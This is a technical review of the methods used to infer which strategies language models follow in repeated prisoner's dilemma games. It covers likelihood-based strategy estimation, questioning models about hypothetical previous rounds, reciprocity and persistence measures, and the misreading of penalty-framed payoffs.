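The researchers also conclude that people with fixed partners sorted themselves into cooperative and defecting groups. Part of their evidence is that partners always ended up in the same first-stage group. The method makes this very likely, because two fixed partners share every round of mutual cooperation and mutual defection and so have identical counts of those outcomes. People who changed partners are the fairer comparison for the claim about sorting, and they did not sort into these groups.

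Behavior changed most in the first 25 rounds, while people were still exploring. Two people defected against each other for most of the middle 50 rounds, then began cooperating in the last 25. Montero-Porras and colleagues conclude that shorter experiments mainly capture learning. This may not apply directly to language models, whose weights don't change during a game, although the history in their prompts grows. Llama 2 returned to full cooperation with a constant defector only after about round 50, so a ten-round game would have missed it.

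Clustering is a useful check on language models' games because it could reveal a kind of play that none of the standard strategies describes. But it can only find patterns in what the researcher measures, and this study measured responses to the previous round. The player described earlier, which tries to play tit-for-tat but copies the opponent's move from two rounds before, would cooperate about half the time after each of the four outcomes if its opponent played at random. The method would then group it with players that toss a coin. To detect the misreading, the researcher would also have to measure how the player's moves depend on earlier rounds.

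## Estimating strategies by likelihood

Strategy frequency estimation also starts from a list of named strategies, but it doesn't have to label each game with one. It finds the mix of strategies and the error rate that together make all the recorded moves most likely. A typical result would be that 60% of players use grim trigger and 40% use tit-for-tat, and that players depart from their strategy in 12% of rounds.

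Economists developed the method for experiments with people, beginning with Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011). *Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2024) applied it to learning algorithms and a language model. The derivation below follows that version.

### From moves to a likelihood

The method assumes that each player picks one strategy and keeps it throughout the game. In every round, the player makes the move that the strategy prescribes with probability b, and makes the other move, an execution error, with probability 1 − b. The value of b lies between one half and one. Suppose a player's record has n rounds, and m of the moves agree with candidate strategy k. If the player is using that strategy, the probability of the record is

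P(k) = bᵐ(1 − b)ⁿ⁻ᵐ.

The researcher doesn't know which strategy the player uses, so the next step weights each candidate by its share of the population, φ_k, and adds up the results. For player i this gives Σ_k φ_k P_i(k). The players' records are assumed to be independent, so their probabilities multiply, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

ln L = Σ_i ln( Σ_k φ_k P_i(k) ).

The estimates are the shares and the value of b that maximize ln L, with the shares adding up to one.

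The formula uses only the number of moves that agree with a strategy. Two departures in the last two rounds of a game therefore count the same as two scattered at random, although the first pattern looks much more like a plan.

### Fitting the shares

No formula gives the best shares directly, so a program improves a guess step by step. *stratEst*, a software package for this kind of estimation, combines two standard procedures. One of them, expectation-maximization, repeats these steps:

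1. Guess the shares and b.
2. For each player, calculate the probability that the player uses each strategy, given the guess. By Bayes' rule this is φ_k P_i(k) divided by the sum of the same quantity over all candidates.
3. Average these probabilities over the players to get new shares.
4. Calculate the expected number of moves that agree with the players' strategies, and divide it by the total number of moves to get a new b.
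5. Return to step 2 until the numbers stop changing.

In a made-up example, ten players each play 20 rounds. Six match grim trigger in 18 rounds and tit-for-tat in 15. The other four match grim trigger in 14 rounds and tit-for-tat in 17.

| | Share of grim trigger | Share of tit-for-tat | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting guess | 50% | 50% | 0.80 |
| After one pass | 59.7% | 40.3% | 0.878 |
| After two passes | 60.0% | 40.0% | 0.880 |

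The procedure converges quickly here because every player clearly fits one candidate better than the other. Step 2 also gives a result for each player, which is useful when a researcher wants to know about one game rather than the whole population.

The standard method gives every player the same b. *Heterogeneous trembles and model selection in the strategy frequency estimation method* (Bland, 2025) relaxes this assumption, which can matter a lot when a researcher pools several language models. Each move that fits one candidate but not another multiplies the likelihood ratio between them by b/(1 − b). This factor is 49 for a model that departs from its strategy in 2% of rounds and 2.3 for one that departs in 30%. A shared error rate of 16% would give both models a factor of about 5, which overstates the evidence from the erratic model's moves.

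### The same 20 moves with three lists

Suppose an opponent cooperates throughout a 20-round game except in round 12. The model cooperates in rounds 1 to 12, defects in rounds 13 to 18, and cooperates in rounds 19 and 20. A grim trigger player would defect from round 13 onwards, which matches 18 of the model's 20 moves. A tit-for-tat player would defect only in round 13, which matches 15.

With b = 0.9, the likelihoods are 0.9¹⁸ × 0.1² for grim trigger and 0.9¹⁵ × 0.1⁵ for tit-for-tat, a ratio of 9³, or 729. If the two strategies are equally common in the population, the probability that this player uses grim trigger is 729/730, or 99.9%. This result depends on b and on how common each strategy is, both of which are estimated from the wider population. With b = 0.8, the ratio would fall to 64. If only 1% of players used grim trigger, the probability would be 88% even at b = 0.9.

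But 99.9% is the probability of grim trigger *given that the player uses one of these two strategies*. The next table shows how this probability changes as strategies are added to the list, with b still at 0.9 and all strategies on each list assumed equally common. The added strategies are win-stay lose-shift, which agrees with 19 of the 20 moves when judged against the actual previous round, and a strategy that responds to a defection by defecting for six rounds and then cooperating again, which agrees with all 20.

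| Candidates on the list | Tit-for-tat | Grim trigger | Win-stay lose-shift | Six-round punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.1% | 99.9% | – | – |
| Three | 0.0% | 10.0% | 90.0% | – |
| Four | 0.0% | 1.1% | 9.9% | 89.0% |

Changing the list of candidate strategies made a near-certain answer very unlikely, even though the data stayed the same. This also changes the practical conclusion, because grim trigger never returns to cooperation after a defection and a six-round punishment does. The estimated error rate depends on the list too. Grim trigger needs two errors to explain this record and the six-round punishment needs none, so misinterpreting the record can inflate the estimated error rate.

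Even the last candidate may not be the strategy the model was following. A model following grim trigger would produce the same moves if its prompt showed only the previous six rounds, because the defection in round 12 would drop out of the prompt in round 19. Its apparent forgiveness would result only from the experimenter's limit on the prompt.

The same problem arises with human players. Romero and Rosokha (2017) studied long repeated games and found the usual strategies, mainly tit-for-tat, grim trigger and always defect. They also found that players' choices depended on more than the previous round, in ways that explained why cooperation fell during a game. They warn that the usual estimates may overlook these features.

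### What the method found for Llama and GPT-3.5

Fontana and colleagues applied strategy frequency estimation to their 100-round games against opponents that cooperated at random with probability a. Their candidates were always cooperate, always defect, two kinds of random player, tit-for-tat, a version of tit-for-tat that opens with defection, grim trigger, and win-stay lose-shift. They chose this list because it covered more than 75% of the human play in earlier studies.

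Llama 3 was closest to grim trigger at every value of a. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were closest to grim trigger against hostile opponents, and to always cooperate once the opponent cooperated more than about 60% of the time. The paper is inconsistent about where this change happens, because its discussion puts Llama 2's switch at a cooperation rate above 70% and describes GPT-3.5's as a smoother transition that starts above 20%.

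The estimates are now mainly of historical interest, but they are a good test of what a strategy label means, because the opponents were simple enough that we can work out what each candidate strategy would have done against them.

A grim-trigger player cooperates up to and including the round in which its opponent first defects. Against a random opponent, this is round 1/(1 − a) on average. After that, grim trigger and always defect prescribe the same move. The second column below shows how many rounds in a 100-round game can distinguish the two strategies. The third shows how often a ten-round window would contain no defection by the opponent.

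| Opponent's cooperation rate a | Rounds in which the two strategies differ | Ten-round windows without a defection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 | almost none |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 35% |

At a = 0.5, the choice between the labels therefore depends on about two moves out of 100. If the model cooperates in both and b is 0.95, the likelihood ratio in favor of grim trigger is 19², or 361, which is enough for a confident estimate.

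Fontana and colleagues played 100 games at each value of a, so they had roughly 200 of these opening moves at a = 0.5. They also found that all three models rarely defected first, which is good evidence that the models weren't simply playing always defect, but much weaker evidence that an opponent's defection triggered the change. A strategy that cooperates in round 1 and then defects whatever happens differs from grim trigger in only one round per game on average, and it wasn't on the list.

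Games against friendlier opponents are more informative. At a = 0.9, a grim-trigger player would cooperate in about 10% of rounds and a tit-for-tat player in about 90%. Llama 3 cooperated in less than 30% of rounds at a = 0.9 and in nearly all rounds at a = 1, which is fairly close to grim trigger and very different from tit-for-tat.

But Llama 3 saw only the last ten rounds. At a = 0.9, at least 35% of its prompts contained no defection by the opponent. Llama 3 cooperated less than 30% of the time, so it must have defected in response to some of these prompts, when it could see no defection to punish. It may have been exploiting a partner that seemed to tolerate defection, or repeating its own recent moves. Defecting is the best reply to a random opponent, so if Llama 3 was exploiting its partner, these defections were a sensible choice, though for a different reason than the label suggests.

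Grim trigger describes GPT-3.5 poorly. Against opponents that cooperated less than half the time, the model cooperated in between 20% and 40% of rounds, while grim trigger would have cooperated in at most 2%. GPT-3.5 must therefore have deviated from grim trigger in at least 18% of rounds. At that error rate, it is hard to say what a strategy label adds. For example, always defecting with a 30% error rate is the same as cooperating at random 30% of the time, so no amount of data can distinguish them.

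Llama 2's label changes with its opponent, so neither grim trigger nor always cooperate describes its strategy in general. A single rule could produce both labels. Suppose a player cooperates in the first round, and afterwards cooperates whenever its opponent has cooperated in at least 70% of the visible rounds. Once the ten-round window is full, it would cooperate about 17% of the time at a = 0.5 and 88% of the time at a = 0.8. Grim trigger would fit its play best at a = 0.5, and always cooperate would fit best at a = 0.8.

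Llama 2's cooperation rate had a similar shape, staying near zero up to a = 0.4 and rising most steeply between 0.6 and 0.7. The match isn't perfect, since at a = 0.7 the made-up player would fit tit-for-tat slightly better than grim trigger or always cooperate, whereas Fontana and colleagues found only those two strategies to be significant matches. Still, a model that responds gradually to how friendly its opponent has been is at least as plausible as one that switches between two fixed strategies.

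### Scores that need not add up to one

Fontana and colleagues report a score between 0 and 1 for each strategy and say that the scores need not add up to one because the method is a mixture approach. In a standard mixture, however, the shares must add up to one, because the method assumes that every player uses one of the candidate strategies.

Their procedure makes the remark harder to explain. They calculate the scores separately for each game and average them over games. With only one record to fit, the likelihood is a weighted average of the candidates' likelihoods, so the best fit puts all the weight on the closest candidate. That candidate would score 1 and the others 0 (unless there was a tie), and averages of such scores would still add up to 1.

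The scores might instead measure how closely the moves resemble each strategy taken alone, and the paper describes them elsewhere as similarities. But always defect and grim trigger agree in 98 rounds out of 100 at a = 0.5, so their scores should be almost equal under this reading, whereas the paper reports a clear preference for grim trigger. The paper also omits some scores for extreme values of a because they were not well defined, and these omissions could leave a total below one.

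The paper gives no formula that would show exactly what the scores measure. The ranking of the strategies is probably usable, but a score of 0.6 for grim trigger doesn't mean the model played grim trigger in 60% of its games.

### Later uses on language models

Cremonini used strategy frequency estimation on the tool-using and debating agents in his thesis. Their opponents (always cooperate, always defect and tit-for-tat) provide little evidence for distinguishing the agents' strategies. Only the tit-for-tat opponent can separate tit-for-tat from grim trigger, and only when the agent defects first. When two candidate strategies fit every game equally well, the likelihood is the same however the program divides their combined share, so the reported division is arbitrary.

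Any real evidence for one candidate strategy over the other has to come from games in which the agent defected without provocation against a tit-for-tat player. That defection is an error under both strategies, so the estimate would depend on how the agent behaved after making it.

Kasberger and colleagues applied the method to an early version of GPT-3.5 playing against itself and estimated a mixture of always cooperate, tit-for-tat, grim trigger and win-stay lose-shift. In the games against random opponents, by contrast, neither tit-for-tat nor win-stay lose-shift was a significant match for GPT-3.5. The opponents and the lists of candidate strategies differed, so the results don't necessarily conflict, but neither can be taken as the strategy GPT-3.5 uses in general.

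The model also cooperated in about 75% to 80% of rounds even when the researchers changed the reward for mutual cooperation or the weight of future rounds. A model can therefore receive sensible strategy labels while showing no sign that it takes the payoffs into account.

### Checking the estimates against known strategies

The best way to test the method is to apply it to players whose strategies are known. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2019), in *Strategy Choice in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, had human participants state their strategies, then tried to recover those strategies from round-by-round choices alone. The statistical methods recovered them fairly well.

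Most participants had chosen always defect, tit-for-tat or grim trigger, which are simple strategies that researchers put on nearly every list of candidates. The result is good evidence that the method works when players use strategies the researcher has thought of. It is much weaker evidence that the method works for language models, since nobody has shown that they use the same three strategies.

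Kasberger and colleagues could check their estimates even more directly, because most of their players were Q-learning algorithms. A Q-learning algorithm keeps a table of the estimated long-run value of each move after each recent history of play. Once it has finished learning, it plays the move with the highest value, so a researcher can read its strategy from the table.

The trained algorithms made no errors, so any two cooperative strategies that met would have been indistinguishable from their moves. The researchers therefore let each pair play for 50 rounds, forced one player to depart from its strategy in three randomly chosen rounds, and used only the other player's moves for the estimate. They ran 1,000 such simulations for each setting. For algorithms that remembered one round, the estimated shares differed only slightly from those in the tables.

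This success came partly from having the tables. While reading them, the researchers found a strategy that earlier work had not documented, which cooperates only after mutual defection. When they added it to the candidates, it was the most common strategy among one-round algorithms when the reward for cooperation and the weight of future rounds were both high. Two players using it alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat, grim trigger and win-stay lose-shift would each match at most about half of their moves.

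The algorithms almost never learned grim trigger, although it is common among people. A list of strategies borrowed from human experiments would have included grim trigger and missed a strategy that the algorithms used often. Researchers who study language models usually borrow the same lists, and they can't look up a missing strategy in a table because a language model doesn't have one.

### Players that randomise

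The usual candidates prescribe a definite move after every history, and the method treats any other move as an error. Breitmoser challenges this approach based on a re-analysis of four experiments with people, from which he concluded that most participants play a strategy he calls semi-grim whenever it is an equilibrium strategy. A semi-grim player cooperates with a high probability after mutual cooperation, a low probability after mutual defection, and an intermediate probability after only one player has defected, regardless of which one. In the notation used earlier, p(CC) > p(CD) = p(DC) > p(DD).

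Such a player doesn't reciprocate, because its response to a one-sided defection doesn't depend on who defected. But fitting a list of deterministic strategies can make a group of semi-grim players look like a mixture of reciprocators and grim punishers. Suppose all the players use the same strategy, cooperating with probability 0.95 after mutual cooperation, 0.35 after a one-sided defection and 0.05 after mutual defection. Written as memory-one strategies, tit-for-tat and grim trigger differ only in p(DC), so only a player's moves after it alone has defected can distinguish them. If each player reaches that outcome three times, about 28% will cooperate at least twice and fit tit-for-tat better, while the other 72% will fit grim trigger better.

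Other evidence favours deterministic strategies. Kasberger and colleagues cite a later experiment in which experienced players could choose strategies that randomise, but still tended to choose always defect, tit-for-tat and grim trigger. However, people may simplify a strategy when they have to state it, so this doesn't prove that they use deterministic rules when they choose one move at a time. The Brussels players with fixed partners don't quite fit semi-grim either, because on average they cooperated more often after being exploited than after exploiting their partner.

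Breitmoser's criticism applies more strongly to language models. A model usually assigns a probability to each possible answer, and the program running it draws one at random, so its moves can be random even if nothing in its reasoning refers to chance. When a researcher runs 100 games with one model, the players in the estimate are all copies of the same system. If the estimate is 72% grim trigger and 28% tit-for-tat, a single randomising strategy used in every game is a simpler explanation than the model choosing between the two rules for each game.

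The amount of randomness in a model's moves depends partly on temperature, a setting that experimenters choose. Fontana and colleagues used 0.7 in their main games and repeated some of them at 0.1 and 1.0. The general trends were very similar, but GPT-3.5's cooperation rose roughly linearly with the opponent's at high temperature and much more abruptly at low temperature. The method would therefore count some of the randomness due to temperature as GPT-3.5's execution errors.

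## Asking for a response to every possible previous round

A move sequence contains a player's replies only to rounds that occurred. In the ten-round games that Pal and colleagues ran between models, no model defected before the last round, so the records contain no replies to a defection. Researchers can get the missing replies by describing a previous round to the model, whether or not it took place, and asking for the next move. Experimental economists call this the strategy method when they use it with people.

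In their main experiment, Pal and colleagues ask five such questions, each 50 times in separate calls. One asks for the opening move. Each of the other four gives one possible outcome of the previous round and the points both players got from it. The answers give the five numbers of a memory-one strategy directly, without a list of candidate strategies or an estimated error rate. Pal and colleagues note in their review of related work that Suzuki and Arita had earlier questioned Llama 2 in a similar way, 50 times for each possible pair of previous rounds.

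### Fifty answers to each question

The prompt uses the neutral labels L and R and the standard payoffs, and describes the interaction as lasting "several rounds". The table gives the number of cooperative answers out of 50.

| Model | Opening | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD | Nearest named strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | Forgiver |
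| GPT-4o | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Grim trigger |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41 | 50 | 0 | 1 | 21 | Win-stay lose-shift |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 27 | 50 | Between win-stay lose-shift and Forgiver |
| Llama 3.3 | 50 | 50 | 13 | 49 | 28 | Generous tit-for-tat |

All five models always cooperated after mutual cooperation, and four of them always defected after being exploited. They differed mainly in what they did after defecting themselves, which never happens in games of constant cooperation.

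The labels in the last column are approximate. After mutual defection, win-stay lose-shift always cooperates and grim trigger never does, so Gemini's 42% is slightly closer to grim trigger. In the version with a 1% chance of stopping, Pal and colleagues list the same 42% for Gemini and call the strategy grim trigger. The 95% interval for 21 out of 50 runs from 29% to 56%, so the true rate could be closer to either strategy. Llama's label is also imprecise, because generous tit-for-tat forgives with the same small probability after CD and DD, but Llama cooperated 26% of the time after CD and 56% after DD, and the intervals don't overlap.

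The percentages also depend on the temperature setting. The researchers set it to zero for every model except GPT-5, so those models nearly always gave their most likely answer. A model that gave cooperation a 51% chance could therefore cooperate in all 50 calls. A count of 50 shows that cooperation was consistently the more likely answer, but not how much more likely it was.

A separate control helps show whether the models used the rule that the game repeats. When the prompt described a single round with no further interaction, Claude, GPT-4o and GPT-5 defected in all 50 calls and Gemini in 42. Their cooperative openings in the repeated game must have depended on the prospect of more rounds. Llama cooperated in all 50 calls here too, so its opening move may have nothing to do with repetition. It might reflect a preference for the letter L, which stood for cooperation throughout, although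 Llama mostly answered R after being exploited.

With a complete memory-one strategy, researchers can calculate how a model would do against opponents it has never played. To test for equilibrium, they only need to check whether any of the 32 deterministic memory-one strategies earns more against the model's strategy than the model's strategy earns against itself. All five of the models' strategies pass in an infinitely long game. With a 1% chance of stopping, only GPT-4o's and Llama's do.

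### Three numbers instead of a name

Since a label can hide the difference between 42% and 100%, it is often better to describe a strategy by how the next move depends on the last round. Han and colleagues use three contrasts for this. Two came up earlier: reciprocity, the effect of the other player's last move, and persistence, the effect of the player's own. The third is

matching = [p(CC) + p(DD) − p(CD) − p(DC)] / 2

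Matching measures how much more often the player cooperates after both players made the same move than after they made different moves. Each contrast ranges from −1 to 1.

Gemini's probabilities after CC, CD, DC and DD are 1, 0, 0.02 and 0.42, which gives:

reciprocity = (1 + 0.02 − 0 − 0.42) / 2 = 0.30

persistence = (1 + 0 − 0.02 − 0.42) / 2 = 0.28

matching = (1 + 0.42 − 0 − 0.02) / 2 = 0.70

The next table gives the same calculation for the other models and for two reference strategies.

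| Strategy or model | Reciprocity | Persistence | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Forgiver) | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o (grim trigger) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5 | 0.27 | −0.27 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.58 | −0.14 | 0.16 |

Gemini and GPT-5 respond almost identically except after a round in which they defected and the other player cooperated. Gemini then nearly always defects again, while GPT-5 cooperates about half the time.

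The strategies "always cooperate" and "always defect" both score zero on all three contrasts, so a full description also needs the average of the four probabilities. Adding half the sum of the contrasts to that average gives p(CC), which for Gemini is 0.36 + (0.30 + 0.28 + 0.70)/2 = 1. The other three probabilities can be calculated the same way with some signs changed, so only the opening move has to be reported separately.

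Han and colleagues warn against a shortcut that other researchers often take, which is to use p(CD) − p(DC) as a measure of reciprocity. Subtracting reciprocity from persistence shows what it really measures:

persistence − reciprocity = [2p(CD) − 2p(DC)] / 2 = p(CD) − p(DC)

A player might cooperate 90% of the time after CC, 60% after CD, 40% after DC and 10% after DD. Whatever its own last move was, it cooperates 30 percentage points more often if the other player cooperated, so its reciprocity is 0.30. Its persistence is larger, at 0.50, so p(CD) − p(DC) is +0.20. Taken alone, that difference looks like the opposite of reciprocity, because the player cooperates more often after being exploited than after exploiting someone.

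### Following one's own last move

Persistence was higher than reciprocity in all five models that Han and colleagues tested, so by the identity above, every model cooperated more often after being exploited than after exploiting its partner. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the 95% interval for the gap between these two rates only just excludes zero. The gap was 0.14 for GPT-5.4 Nano, 0.40 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and 0.50 for Grok 4.20. Qwen3's gap of 0.84 means that it cooperated at least 84% of the time after being exploited and at most 16% of the time after exploiting its partner. Qwen3's reciprocity was negative, while the other four models still responded to their partners in the expected direction.

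By contrast, four of the five models that Pal and colleagues tested cooperated more often after DC than after CD. The fifth, GPT-4o, never cooperated after either. Their study used different models, without personas or an announced last round, so the two results don't contradict each other.

The methods could also produce different results from the same model. Combining games played with different strategies, as with the personas discussed earlier, can exaggerate persistence because only players who cooperate can be exploited. Asking about each outcome the same number of times avoids this problem.

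But a prompt that shows only one previous round might miss real persistence. A model shown nine rounds of its own moves may continue the pattern simply because it is there, and a single round contains almost no pattern.

### Showing two rounds instead of one

Pal and colleagues also asked for moves after every possible pair of previous rounds. This takes 21 questions: one for the opening, four for round two and 16 for later rounds.

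GPT-4o stayed close to grim trigger. It cooperated in at least 43 of 50 calls whenever the last round was CC, and in at most 4 after anything else. Claude's answers changed much more:

| Last round | One round shown | Two shown, CC before | Two shown, CD before | Two shown, DC before | Two shown, DD before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| CD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DC | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
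| DD | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |

When shown one previous round, Claude always cooperated after exploiting its partner. When shown two, it cooperated after exploiting its partner only if the partner had exploited it in the earlier round, which would make Claude's own defection a retaliation.

This change has large effects in play. Take an opponent that defects in rounds 2 and 3 and otherwise cooperates. These are the moves that Claude's two sets of answers imply:

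| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent | C | D | D | C | C | C |
| Claude, from one-round answers | C | C | D | C | C | C |
| Claude, from two-round answers | C | C | D | D | D | D |

Claude's one-round answers imply that it forgives at once, but its two-round answers imply that it defects for the rest of the game against a partner that has gone back to cooperating. A researcher who called Claude a Forgiver based on the first experiment would have to explain the defections from round 4 onwards as errors.

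Claude may also have misread some of the two-round histories. In the CC and DD rows, its answers match what Forgiver would play if the *earlier* round had been the last one. The prompt lists the earlier round first, so Claude might have responded to the wrong line. Or it might have been retaliating late for a defection it had not yet punished. A simple mix-up of the two rounds can't explain the DC row, where Claude did the opposite of what Forgiver would play after the earlier round.

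Asking about the previous two rounds instead of one shows that GPT-5's response to being exploited depends on the round before the exploitation. It never cooperated if that round was mutual cooperation, but it cooperated in 46 of 50 calls if it had exploited its partner in that round, so it seems to accept retaliation that it provoked.

Llama became very lenient. When it had been exploited once after a round of mutual cooperation, it still cooperated in 38 of 50 calls. It defected in every call only after being exploited twice in a row. An opponent that defected every second round would earn about 3.7 points per round in a long game, compared with 3 for steady cooperation. Llama's two-round strategy is therefore not an equilibrium, although its one-round strategy was.

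Even small changes in the description of a single round affected the answers. When told that both players had defected in "the first round" and that this was the second, Llama cooperated in 50 of 50 calls and Gemini in 4. When the wording was "the previous round" and "a new round", Llama cooperated in 28 and Gemini in 21. A memory-one strategy would give the same answer in both cases. The models may have taken the round number into account, or just reacted to the wording.

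### From a hypothetical round to a real game

Games in which both players always cooperate can't show whether the model's answers predict how it plays after a defection. A better test would use a scripted opponent that defects at chosen points, show the model the full history of the game, and compare its moves with the ones its earlier answers imply.

Some of the questions also describe situations that the model would never create. Claude always defected after being exploited, so it would not normally reach a history in which it was exploited and then cooperated. Its answer to that history affects play only after an error, such as a parser recording the wrong move.

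A model can misread a hypothetical round just as it can misread a real one. One common mistake is to confuse its own move with the other player's, which swaps p(CD) and p(DC). The reciprocity and persistence contrasts then swap too, while the matching contrast stays the same. A model trying to play tit-for-tat would therefore appear to repeat its own last move. If Claude had made this mistake consistently, its intended strategy would have been to cooperate after being exploited and defect after exploiting the other player. That strategy is odd enough to make the mistake unlikely. GPT-4o's answers provide no such evidence against the mistake, because grim trigger prescribes the same move after CD and DC. Asking GPT-4o in a separate call which player had defected would show whether it makes this mistake.

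The answers also depend on the wording of the prompt. When Pal and colleagues added the sentence "Play like a pro", the number of times Claude cooperated after exploiting its partner fell from 50 to 5, which changed its strategy from Forgiver to something close to win-stay lose-shift. With the same addition, Llama switched to grim trigger.

### Having the model write its strategy as a program

Sixteen questions cover every possible history of two rounds, and each further round multiplies that number by four. Willis, Du and Leibo (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Lead to Cooperation*, avoided this growth by asking GPT-4o for a whole strategy. GPT-4o first described a strategy in ordinary language and then rewrote it as a Python program, which could respond to any history in a match of 1,000 rounds.

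They asked GPT-4o for aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies, using three styles of prompt, and collected 25 programs for each combination of strategy type and prompt style. In one style, GPT-4o just wrote a strategy. In another, it also criticised and revised its first attempt. In the third, it planned for a situation described in a story, such as a trade negotiation, and then adapted the plan to the game.

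With the simplest prompt, an aggressive program earned an average of 2.09 points per round against a cooperative one, which earned 1.55. Two aggressive programs playing each other earned 1.81 each, well above the 1 point they would have got if both had always defected, so aggressive programs sometimes cooperated. After self-criticism, they cooperated more, and the scores in matches between aggressive and cooperative programs rose to 2.57 and 2.53. Neutral programs scored almost the same as cooperative ones with every prompt, which Willis and colleagues interpret as a bias towards cooperation.

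One reason for choosing programs was that language models can miss simple patterns, such as an opponent copying their moves, when they pick one move at a time. Many of the programs include routines to detect such patterns. For the same reason, a program is a poor guide to how GPT-4o would play move by move. The program might reliably recognise tit-for-tat in a match where GPT-4o, rereading the history each round, would not.

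Programs do make some misunderstandings much easier to find. The faulty tit-for-tat player described earlier, which copies the opponent's move from two rounds before, is hard to recognise in a log of moves. If GPT-4o described tit-for-tat correctly but wrote code with that fault, anyone comparing the code with the description could spot the wrong index before the game started.

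## Misread objectives and recording faults that look like defection

A model can read every number in a payoff table correctly and still be wrong about whether high numbers are good or bad. If the experiment gives payoffs as penalties, a model that makes this mistake is in effect playing another prisoner's dilemma, in which the two moves swap roles. A cooperative player is then recorded as a defector, and a selfish player as a cooperator.

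*FAIRGAME* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) introduced a software framework for running games between language models, and the framework's prisoner's dilemma uses penalties. Han and colleagues used the framework for their penalty-scaling games, and *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* also used it, so the risk affects much of the evidence about strategy labels.

### One table, two dilemmas

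The prompt tells a story about a criminal interrogation and calls the two moves Option A and Option B. Arranged by those labels, the original penalties from the scaling games are:

| | Other plays A | Other plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player plays A** | 6 (other gets 6) | 0 (other gets 10) |
| **Player plays B** | 10 (other gets 0) | 2 (other gets 2) |

A is defection, because it gives a player the lower penalty whatever the other player does (6 instead of 10, or 0 instead of 2). B is cooperation.

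If a player instead treats the numbers as rewards, B earns more whatever the other player does (10 instead of 6, or 2 instead of 0), but both players do better if they both play A than if they both play B. In the earlier notation, T, R, P and S are 10, 6, 2 and 0, so this is also a prisoner's dilemma, but here A is the cooperative move.

The same thing happens with any prisoner's dilemma. A player who confuses whether high or low numbers are better ranks the four outcomes in reverse, which produces a prisoner's dilemma with the moves swapped. The next table shows how the log would record a player who makes this mistake consistently.

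| What the player is trying to do | What the log shows |
|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Always defects |
| Always defect | Always cooperates |
| Tit-for-tat | Defects first, then copies the other's last move |
| Grim trigger | Defects until the other cooperates, then cooperates for good |

If two players both mistake penalties for points and try to play tit-for-tat, they will open with A and keep copying each other. After ten rounds, each will believe it has earned 60 points by cooperating. The log will show 20 defections in total and a penalty of 60 for each player, when real cooperation would have given each a penalty of 20. Comparing the moves with a list of strategies wouldn't reveal the mistake, because both players' moves exactly match the always-defect strategy.

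The mistake changes only one of the three contrasts introduced earlier. If p′ is the player's intended probability of cooperating and p is the one in the log, then p(CC) = 1 − p′(DD), p(CD) = 1 − p′(DC), p(DC) = 1 − p′(CD) and p(DD) = 1 − p′(CC). Substituting these into the formulas reverses the sign of matching and leaves reciprocity and persistence unchanged. A player trying to use win-stay lose-shift would score −1 on matching instead of 1. A tit-for-tat player scores zero either way, so the mistake would not show up in that player's contrasts.

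### An early suspicion about Claude

*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* raises the possibility that Claude 3.5 Haiku misread its objective. In Vietnamese, with the penalties multiplied by 0.1, the model appeared to maximise its penalties instead of minimising them. The researchers inferred this from its play and don't report asking the model which outcomes it preferred.

High penalties alone are weak evidence that the players mistook penalties for rewards. A selfish player who makes this mistake will play B, and if both players do that, each gets a penalty of only 2, the lowest they can both achieve. Players who misread the numbers get high penalties only if they also cooperate by playing A. Selfish players who understand the game also play A and get the same penalties.

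Splitting the results by persona would help show whether a misreading caused the high penalties. The framework gives each player a line such as "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". A misreading would be a plausible cause if the high penalties came mainly from pairs with cooperative personas, but they would be expected from selfish pairs.

The paper makes the same reversal in its description of the game. It calls the table entries payoffs and orders them T (10) > R (6) > P (2) > S (0), which makes A the cooperative move, but then treats A as defection throughout the analysis.

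### Personas with the opposite effect

Han and colleagues report much stronger signs of a reversal. They compared how often each model cooperated when given a cooperative persona and when given a selfish one. The table gives the first rate minus the second, in percentage points, so a negative number means the model cooperated more when told it was selfish.

| Model | Two smallest penalty scales | Other eight scales |
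|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −22.2 | +20.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −13.5 | +1.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | −45.6 | +22.4 |
| Qwen3 235B | −91.1 | −67.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | −44.1 | −30.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +57.7 | +68.0 |

Qwen and Grok cooperated more when given the selfish persona than the cooperative one at every scale. Across all scales, Qwen cooperated in 7.2% of rounds with the cooperative persona and 79.8% with the selfish one. The models would produce this pattern if they read the penalties as rewards, because a cooperative player would then choose A and a selfish player would choose B. This explanation is a deduction from the payoff table; Han and colleagues make no claim about the cause and didn't test whether the models understood which numbers were good.

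They think the story's ambiguity is the most likely explanation. A suspect can cooperate with a partner in crime or with the police. If Qwen takes "cooperative" to mean helping the police, it will betray its partner even though it has read the penalties correctly. They also suggest that differences in the companies' later training may explain why Qwen and Grok respond this way. Both explanations could be true, since training could affect how a model interprets the story.

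Misreading fits Qwen's results better than Grok's. At the eight larger scales, Grok cooperated about 95% of the time with the selfish persona and 65% with the cooperative one (calculated from the published averages). A cooperative player that consistently read the penalties as rewards should rarely have chosen B, but Grok chose it in most rounds. The matching contrast supports misreading only weakly. Qwen has the only clearly negative score of the five main models, but it is −0.085, and Grok's is indistinguishable from zero. Both scores combine the two personas.

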